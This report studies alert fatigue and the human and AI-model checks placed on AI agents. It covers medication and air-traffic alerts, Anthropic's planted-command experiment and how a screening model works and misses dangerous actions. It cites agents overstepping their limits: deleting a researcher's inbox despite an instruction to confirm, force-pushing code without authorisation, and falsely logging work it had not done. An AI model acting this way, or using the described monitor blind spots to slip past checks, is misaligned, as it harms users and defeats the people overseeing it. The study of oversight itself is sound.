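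False alarms don't always harm a person's other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied with traffic alerts less as false alerts increased, but performed better on a simultaneous task similar to flying. They may have stopped letting the alerts interrupt them. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said "we don’t rely on those alerts, so there’s no fatigue involved there". If workers stop relying on alerts, a firm could lose most of the value of its alert system without hearing a complaint.

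Too much reliance is also dangerous. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues describe operators' apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009). The takeover lawyer is more exposed to this than the buyer. The agent gives no alert for contracts it judges harmless, and after 50 accurate alerts the lawyer may stop sampling them.

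### Medication alerts in hospitals and clinics

Most of the research on alert fatigue comes from medicine, where software warns prescribers about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug combinations. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts overall, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. An earlier analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an override rate of 90%.

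These rates show that people dismiss most alerts, but many of those dismissals are appropriate. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and most of those overrides were correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which experts judged the overrides. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. If clinicians override 800 of 1,000 alerts, that range means that anywhere from none to about 565 of the overrides could be inappropriate.

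Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. That is a good reason to worry about them, but it doesn't show that the number of alerts caused the overrides.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing the cause. It compared two explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013, which included about 1.27 million reminders (for vaccines or blood tests, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts. The first explanation is cognitive overload, in which people have too much information and too little time to find the useful part. The second is desensitisation, in which repeated exposure to the same alert makes people respond to it less and less.

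The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and a further 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. A repeat was the same alert sent to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, so being busy did not in itself explain the overrides.

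As a rough illustration of the 30% drop, if a clinician accepts 20% of three reminders per visit, the average is 0.6 accepted reminders. If a fourth reminder lowers the rate to 14%, the average is 0.56. The total hardly changes. This could be because the clinician has time to act on about the same number of things at each visit, or because the clinician reads every reminder and finds the fourth one useless. The records don't show which explanation is right, because nobody checked whether the overrides were appropriate.

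The results for drug alerts were less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance had little room to fall. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients were sicker, whereas overload would be expected to make them accept fewer.

Ancker and colleagues found no support for desensitisation. They followed acceptance of six new reminders over time, and only one, for the flu vaccine, showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and they cite an earlier study that found the opposite, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a randomised trial of public health messages, in which each additional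 message per week cut the odds of remembering the content by 41%. Random assignment makes this trial better evidence of cause, but it measured whether people remembered the messages, not whether they acted on them.

The hospital research therefore supports cutting repeated alerts. It's much weaker on whether extra alerts make a careful person miss a warning that matters.

### A missing "cry wolf" effect in air traffic control

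Air traffic control offers a test of whether false alarms always teach people to ignore real ones. Controllers' software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They classified each alert as true or false, then checked whether an aircraft changed course, how quickly it did so, and whether the two aircraft came too close.

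Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more missed responses to true ones, slower responses or more losses of safe separation. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

That last observation may explain the result. A controller watches the radar continuously and often sees the conflict without help, so an alert confirms what the controller already suspects. A supervisor who is doing other work until the purchasing agent raises an alert depends on what the alert shows. A lawyer who has spent the morning reading the same contracts as the agent depends on it less.

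The comparison also rests on only five facilities, and its false alert rate of 47% is modest compared with rates reported elsewhere. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances. They based this partly on whether controllers responded, so a warning that a controller wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system and judged 313 of them false. Finding no cry wolf effect at 47% is weak evidence about a system like that one, but it does show that a high false alarm rate doesn't inevitably harm the response to true alerts.

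### One dangerous command among the prompts

The most direct evidence about people supervising AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest.

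Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a second AI model that checks the agent's steps and blocks those it judges dangerous.

| | Screening model blocked it | Screening model allowed it | Total |
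|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the screening model stopped 89.0%. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the model allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the screening model's rate stayed flat. This comparison is close to the measure Ray and colleagues propose, because every planted command had a known right answer and the early prompts provided a baseline.

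But the decline explains only a small part of the failure. Even if testers had kept up their early performance, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may have had a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, and others may have trusted the agent or failed to recognise the danger. A supervisor who sees only five prompts a day would avoid the decline but could still approve dangerous commands for these other reasons.

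The decline could have more than one cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The article doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the command, or how many testers had passed 50 prompts by then. If the timing wasn't random, some of the gap could arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

The setting probably made testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe. An engineer whose mistake could delete a customer database has more reason to read the prompt. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous, which made them much easier to spot than an offer with the wrong unit of measure.

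Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result while announcing that the product would become the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a model that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The article doesn't report how often the testers or the model needlessly blocked commands in this experiment. This is less of a problem for the human result, because the testers approved 910 of the 1,053 commands they should have stopped, so they clearly weren't rejecting much.

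Data from real projects point the same way but are harder to interpret. From May to June 2026, Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

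Even if supervisors at work caught dangerous commands twice as often as in the experiment, they would still miss nearly three in four. The study is therefore good evidence that routine approval prompts are a weak defence in coding, but much weaker evidence about a buyer who handles three binding offers a day, each with a price and the firm's money at stake.

### What approval rates prove

Before the experiment, the usual evidence for alert fatigue in coding was the share of prompts that users approved. In March 2026, gu-log (2026) cited an Anthropic figure of 93% and concluded that the security review was theatre. In May, Skeptiklog (2026) used the same figure to call the prompt "a delay, not a safeguard". By August, Anthropic was reporting an approval rate of 97%.

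When most prompts are harmless, a high approval rate is very weak evidence of whether a buyer is reading them. Suppose a buyer sees 1,000 prompts, 20 of them harmful. A buyer who made no mistakes would approve 98%. An attentive buyer who rejects all 20, along with ten harmless ones that look odd, approves 97%. A buyer who rejects 30 at random without reading any prompts also approves 97%, but on average stops fewer than one of the harmful ones.

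The difference between 93% and 97% is also hard to interpret. Users might have become less careful, the agent might have proposed fewer bad steps, or the mix of users and commands might have changed.

Anthropic notes that users reject 3% of individual actions but 39% of plans. This shows that people using the same tool can give a considered "no" when the question is about their goals. But users often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they see danger, so the gap doesn't show how many of the approved actions should have been stopped.

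Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users have decided that the prompts aren't worth answering. Whether or not they are right, a firm that relies on the prompts for safety doesn't get that protection in those sessions.

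A planted error measures attention much better because the firm knows the right answer in advance. The manufacturer could occasionally add a false offer to the buyer's approval queue, such as one with 5,000 brackets changed to 50,000, and make sure the software can't send it. The share of these offers that the buyer stops is an estimate of d in the cost rule, and it can considerably change which offers the buyer should review. In the earlier example, a review was worth its cost above a risk of 0.22%, but a buyer who caught only 13.6% of bad offers should see only offers with a risk above about 1.5%.

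If the buyer stops 40 of 50 offers with planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so a handful of trials is not enough. Planting the errors at random times throughout the day lets the firm tell fatigue apart from detection that is poor all day. The firm should also record how many harmless offers the buyer rejects, since a buyer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

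Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A buyer who learns that every test offer has an extra zero will look for extra zeros. Frequent tests make bad offers more common than in normal work, which may sharpen the buyer's attention. That would improve safety but inflate the test result.

### Can more alerts make work less safe?

It sounds odd that asking a person to check more steps could let more harm through. The argument runs as follows:

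1. Beyond some number of alerts, the supervisor catches a smaller share of the harmful steps among them.
2. The supervisor can't tell in advance which alerts deserve attention, so the decline affects important alerts too.
3. A lower threshold adds mostly alerts about harmless steps.
4. The extra harm that the supervisor overlooks among the original alerts is greater than the harm caught among the new ones.

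The fourth premise can be written as a condition. Let H₁ be the number of harmful steps flagged at the high threshold and H₂ the larger number flagged at the low one, and let d₁ and d₂ be the shares that the supervisor catches in each case. The lower threshold is less safe when

d₂H₂ < d₁H₁.

In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the low threshold flags nine harmful ones instead of six. The buyer would stop fewer harmful messages with the extra alerts only if their catch rate fell from 90% to below 60%. If it fell less than that, the extra alerts would still waste the buyer's time, but the buyer would stop more harmful messages.

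Anthropic's experiment gives the first premise some support, and the hospital studies are consistent with it. The air traffic study shows that the premise can fail when people have their own view of the problem and about half of the alerts are true.

Clearly labelling the most serious alerts might keep people responding to them even as they ignore more of the others. But people don't always choose well which alerts to ignore. In an outpatient study reviewed by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 78% of kidney-related alerts, and only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode just 28.6% of duplicate-drug alerts, although 82% of those overrides were appropriate.

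The third premise is usually true when harm is rare, as it is in the example.

Direct evidence for the fourth premise is scarce. A direct test would compare total harm under two alert thresholds, with everything else the same. Hospitals would be the obvious place to look for one, but only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers would outweigh a tripling of the harmful steps flagged if it applied to every alert, but it applied only to the late ones, so the average over a session would fall by less.

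### A model with an assumed fatigue curve

Turan turned the argument into a simulation in June 2026, using the 125 coding actions described earlier. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. For review number ℓ, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

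A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through because the system didn't flag them or the reviewer missed them.

| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person sees everything |
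|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, showing the reviewer everything is worse than showing about two thirds. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. A reviewer who never tired would catch every dangerous action under full escalation, so the benefit of escalating less comes entirely from that assumption. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that fits the curve to real reviewers.

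The best rates of 64% to 72% aren't suitable targets either. By Turan's labels, 83 of these 125 hard cases, or 66%, needed either approval or a block. A system for ordinary work, where perhaps 2% of steps are harmful, would not need to send two thirds of steps to a person.

Even the count of dangerous actions is open to dispute. A language model played three reviewers, and their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious and compliance-focused reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), but the cautious and pragmatic reviewers agreed less (0.42). The majority view matched Turan's label on 74% of the actions. So another reviewer would have allowed some of the "dangerous" actions that got through.

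Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, whereas Turan's reviewer starts at 100%, which Turan recognises is optimistic. A reviewer who starts at 17% has much less attention to lose, so raising that starting level matters more than saving attention by sending fewer alerts.

Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the buyer follows Turan's curve and harmful messages are spread evenly among the alerts. The high threshold produces 16 alerts, and the buyer stops all six harmful messages among them. The low threshold produces 108 alerts, nine of them about harmful messages. With a capacity of 25, the buyer stops only 4.8 of the nine on average, so the extra alerts make the manufacturer less safe. With a capacity of 50, the buyer stops 6.4, so the extra alerts help slightly.

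Turan's curve also does not account for recovery. If the 108 alerts are spread evenly over a five-day week and the buyer starts fresh each morning, about 22 arrive each day. That is below the smaller of those two capacities, so the buyer stops all nine.

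## What an alert should say and when it should arrive

The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so sending fewer alerts can't fully solve the problem. Supervisors also need enough information to judge the step, and they need it when they can think about it.

### One alert, rewritten

Take the supplier who wants €4.70 per bracket but will accept €4.55 in return for a two-year commitment, here a second order of 50,000 next year. The agent drafts an acceptance, and the buyer's screen shows "Approve message to supplier?" A more useful alert would contain six parts:

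| Part | What the buyer sees | What the buyer can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed step | Email to Supplier 7 accepting €4.55 for 50,000 brackets now and 50,000 next year | Whether this is the right message to send |
| Limit | Your instructions: "one order of 50,000, at €4.00 to €4.60". They mention no second order. | Whether anyone authorised it |
| Evidence | Supplier 7's email of 10:42, and Supplier 12's quote of €4.58 with no commitment | Whether the facts are right and a better option exists |
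| If yes | The manufacturer must pay €455,000 over two years. It saves €1,500 on this order compared with Supplier 12. | Whether the deal is worth it |
| If no | The agent declines and continues with Supplier 12, whose quote is open until Friday | What a refusal costs |
| Time | Answer by 16:30, because the price expires at 17:00. Without an answer, the agent requests one more day and accepts nothing. | Whether the decision can wait |

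The price is inside the band, but the full alert shows that the manufacturer would take on a further €227,500 of purchases to save €1,500.

An alert's description of a step should come from the software that will carry it out and show what the step does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent failures and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

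Quoting the instructions word for word means the buyer doesn't have to remember them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends showing explicitly how an agent's behaviour relates to the user's mandate, because showing more of the agent's activity doesn't ensure good oversight on its own.

An alert's evidence should lead to the original record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

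When an alert describes the consequence of an action, it has to take the agent's earlier steps into account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the prompt also shows where the report's contents came from.

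An alert that includes all this still has to be short. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they sometimes skip the reasoning an agent displays because it is too long or takes too much attention.

### What the extra information achieves

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions about email, cloud documents or procurement, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

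| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference could plausibly range from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version. None of the prompts showed the consequence of refusing or a deadline, so only reasoning supports including them.

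The better prompts also led people to refuse more harmless requests. If the same rates applied to the purchasing agent's 1,000 weekly steps, 20 of them harmful, the fullest prompt would stop about 15 harmful steps instead of nine. It would also block about 57 more harmless steps and take nearly five more hours a week. If the prompt appeared only for three binding offers a day, the extra 17 seconds each would hardly matter. The participants expected trouble in half of their cases, which a buyer at work would not.

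A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface with 12 participants. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent. They were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure, partly because they ran only generic checks.

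*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. This is a good reason to put the supplier's email one click away. It also suggests that a long justification from the agent won't help much if the buyer would have to redo the negotiation to check it.

### Grades, groups and likelihoods

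A firm can sort alerts into three grades. A blocking alert is an approval prompt, used for actions such as making a binding offer. An alert for prompt attention lets the agent continue with other work while the buyer reads something like an odd reply from a supplier. A daily summary lists matters that need no decision, such as suppliers who declined to quote.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two hospitals that used the same service to check drug combinations. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that graded them by severity and 10% at the one that didn't. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software made those alerts hard stops, which guaranteed full compliance. The rates for moderately severe alerts, 29% and 10%, are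 more informative. However, the study didn't randomly assign doctors to the hospitals, and complying with an alert isn't always the right decision. Daily summaries are a sensible way to save attention, but the study doesn't cover them and they lack similar evidence.

Making an urgent alert as bright and loud as possible may backfire. Four experiments in *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase* showed that very conspicuous signals can slow people's reactions.

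Support for grouping alerts comes mostly from advice. Cyprus Mail reports that the research firm IDC tells finance teams to combine related alerts into single incidents and keep prominent warnings for real exceptions. If the purchasing agent misreads a unit of measure in all 20 negotiations, one alert listing them all shows the buyer that the mistakes share a cause. Twenty separate alerts would hide this, and repeated alerts tend to get less attention. But grouping also lets the buyer approve all 20 mistakes with one careless click. The buyer needs to be able to take a case out of the group and decide it separately, because one supplier might quote per hundred while the other 19 quote per bracket.

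An alert can also show how likely the problem is to be real. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared these likelihood alarms with plain ones while people worked on a second task. With likelihood alarms, people trusted the system more, complied with it more often and did better on both tasks. Letting people check the raw data improved their handling of both kinds of alarm, but checking made them worse at the second task only with plain alarms.

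The advantage may depend on how easy the evidence is to reach. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that it disappeared when checking took more effort.

Likelihoods can also mislead if they come from an overconfident agent. A firm with enough checked cases could show past results instead, such as "6 of the last 40 alerts like this were real problems". The buyer can then use that record to decide how much checking to do.

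### When to interrupt

The best evidence on timing comes from programmers at work. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days as an assistant offered 229 unrequested suggestions for improving their code. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared at a natural break, such as just after they committed a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those that appeared mid-task, such as after they declined an edit from the AI.

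Timing may not be the only reason for this difference. Someone who has just rejected the AI's work may not want more of its advice, regardless of when it arrives. The suggestions were also optional improvements, so a developer could ignore them without much consequence. The study supports holding minor alerts until the buyer finishes a task, but it doesn't measure whether people make better decisions about dangerous steps at natural breaks.

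The agent's work has natural breaks too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested having 48 people confirm an agent's work partway through long tasks, after an earlier study found that users disliked confirming only at the end. Checking partway cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. For the contract-reading agent, a natural point would be after the first hundred contracts, before it applies a wrong category to the rest.

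A held alert needs a latest delivery time, which the firm can calculate by counting back from the deadline. In the rewritten alert, the agent needs an answer by 16:30. If the firm gives the buyer an hour to answer and then a colleague an hour and a half, the alert must reach the buyer by 14:00, even in the middle of a meeting. If the buyer finishes another task at noon, the software can deliver the alert then.

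Delaying an alert is safe only if the agent also waits to take the step in question. If the agent is already sending all 20 suppliers the wrong unit of measure, the software should pause it and alert the buyer immediately.

### If nobody answers

What the agent should do when the deadline passes depends on what happens in the meantime:

- Waiting works when delay is cheap. The contract-reading agent can set an ambiguous clause aside and continue with other contracts.
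- A safe option is better when delay itself has a cost. Requesting one more day from Supplier 7 may save the price and commits the manufacturer to nothing.
- Stopping is right when further work could add to the harm. If a quotation contains planted instructions, the agent should end its exchange with that supplier until someone has looked.

The agent should never treat silence as approval of a binding step, since a missed alert would then have the same effect as deliberate approval. The buyer also needs to agree in the plan to what the agent will do if an alert goes unanswered, because even a request for more time may irritate a supplier.

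Blocking every uncertain action also stops some harmless work. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that returns "unknown" when its records are too incomplete to judge an action, and their software blocked those actions as well as clear violations. One of their agents finished 83.3% of its harmless jobs when the records were complete, but 76.7% when they had gaps. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

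The software around the agent has to make it wait for confirmation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

### Plans, single steps and standing rules

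Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to object to.

Suppose users object to 3% of the agent's choices, wherever those choices appear, and reject a plan if they object to anything in it. If the objections are independent, users will reject a plan of n choices with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is about 39% for 16 choices. The whole gap could therefore arise without users giving plans any extra thought. Real plans vary in length and their choices are linked, so this shows only that the two rates aren't enough to determine whether users think harder about plans.

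Other differences may also widen the gap. A user who rejects a plan loses little because the agent hasn't done any work yet. By the time a permission request appears, the user has usually settled the goal.

For a fairer test, the manufacturer could plant the same error, an unauthorised second order, in some plans and some single messages, then compare how often buyers catch it in each. Plans may cause trouble too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study in which involving users in planning didn't lead to appropriate trust.

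Standing rules seem to let an agent ask for approval less often. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second relied on an AI reviewer. A third group chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

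The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group asked to approve every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when prompted. The rules also did not reliably reduce total time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

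Fewer prompts didn't make these people more careful. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why. But the results suggest that a standing rule protects the manufacturer best when it decides the matter outright, for example by forbidding any commitment beyond the current order. The buyer can then judge the strategy in the plan and approve binding offers one at a time. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends a preview of the plan and confirmation of any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

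### Asking for reasons

Mitchell and colleagues propose making supervisors think before they approve. One method is to ask a short question at a high-stakes moment, such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" Another, called pre-commitment, is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This is meant to stop the recommendation from shaping their judgement, and it leaves a record the firm can study. The proposal doesn't require a written reason for every approval, and the paper doesn't test either method.

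Related experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites research on one-off decisions in which withholding information or making people commit to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study in which three such methods failed when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about AI plans on 214 people. Participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some had no questions.

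People who answered questions about assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly less often than people who got no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with lower odds of correct feedback than no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a firm can't rely on users to pick the method that works.

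Under the cost rule for reviews, a question is worth asking when pΔdL > Δc, where Δc is the cost it adds to each review and Δd is the increase in the share of harmful steps caught. Suppose 2% of offers are bad and answering takes €2 of the buyer's time. If a bad offer costs €10,000, the question needs to raise the catch rate by only one percentage point. If the worst outcome is €300 wasted on a sample, the catch rate would have to rise by 33 percentage points.

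Stock answers could wipe out the benefit of asking doctors why they overrode an alert. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode about 92% of them. "Will monitor as recommended" made up 33% of the reasons given, and "will adjust the dose as recommended" another 27.1%. These answers may have been honest, but a doctor who only wanted to clear the screen could have chosen the same ones.

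A question that needs a specific answer is harder to answer with a stock phrase. Before showing Supplier 7's terms, the software could have the buyer enter the highest price and longest commitment they would accept, then compare those figures with the agent's proposal. Entering them takes a few seconds. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality or make a person more attached to a mistaken first view. For example, a buyer who enters €4.40 based on last year's steel prices might then refuse a good offer at €4.50.

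The manufacturer could test the method by using it on a random half of its binding offers and comparing how many planted errors the buyer stops in each half. It should also compare how many good offers the buyer rejects. With only three binding offers a day, a reliable answer would take many months.

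## Letting a second model check the agent first

Clearer alerts still need a person to read them, and a busy agent can produce more than anyone can read well. A firm can have a screening model check the agent's steps first and decide which to allow, which to block and which to send to a person. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. It stopped far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did.

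### How auto mode decides

Auto mode puts each action through the same sequence, which Anthropic described in March 2026 and has since refined:

1. Fixed rules come first. The user can allow, forbid or demand a prompt for particular commands. Auto mode ignores any permission so broad that it would let the agent run almost any code, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the screening model.
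2. The software lets through actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder. Programmers keep a history of these files, so they can inspect and undo an edit later.
3. Everything else, such as system commands and web requests, goes to the screening model. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
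5. If the second judgment is also to block, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.

The screening model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. The software removes the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't argue the model into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where someone may have planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the screening model can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

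Suppose the purchasing agent tries to accept Supplier 7's price of €4.55 with the two-year commitment. A screening model that has the buyer's instructions blocks the message, and the agent asks for a price on a single order instead. The negotiation continues without anyone having to answer a prompt. But the buyer may never hear about the two-year offer, which might have been worth taking, so the firm should list blocked actions in the daily summary.

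Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code returns to approval prompts until the user approves the action in question. In March, unattended runs ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now skips the blocked action and keeps working. A firm that leaves an agent running overnight would therefore need its own alert for repeated blocks.

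### Error rates at each stage

In March, Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. An employee had refused each of these 52 at the time, or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and second judgment | 0.4% | 17% |

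The second judgment cleared about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions the filter had flagged, but also about one in nine of the overeager actions the filter had caught. At these rates, the filter alone would wrongly block about 83 of the purchasing agent's 980 harmless steps a week and miss one or two of the 20 bad ones. The two stages together would wrongly block about four and miss three or four.

The limit of twenty blocks helps explain the choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer wrong blocks, even though a wrong block usually leads only to a retry. With the filter alone, wrong blocks would reach that limit after about 235 actions on average, and the user would have to answer prompts again. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 actions.

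The 17% corresponds to only nine misses in 52, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 8% to 30%. At those rates, the purchasing agent could have anywhere from one or two missed steps a week to six. Anthropic would need about 220 such cases to reduce the margin to five percentage points either way. The filter's 6.6% is harder to interpret because it doesn't match a whole number of misses in 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

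In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request concerned the same work but didn't authorise that step. The model also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

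A buyer could easily cause the same mistake by saying, "Supplier 7 has been good to us, so try to keep them." A screening model might treat this remark about the relationship as consent to a two-year contract. Anthropic's documentation now sets a stricter standard, under which an approval must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Permission to force-push, for example, must name the branch. The model still has to apply that standard correctly each time.

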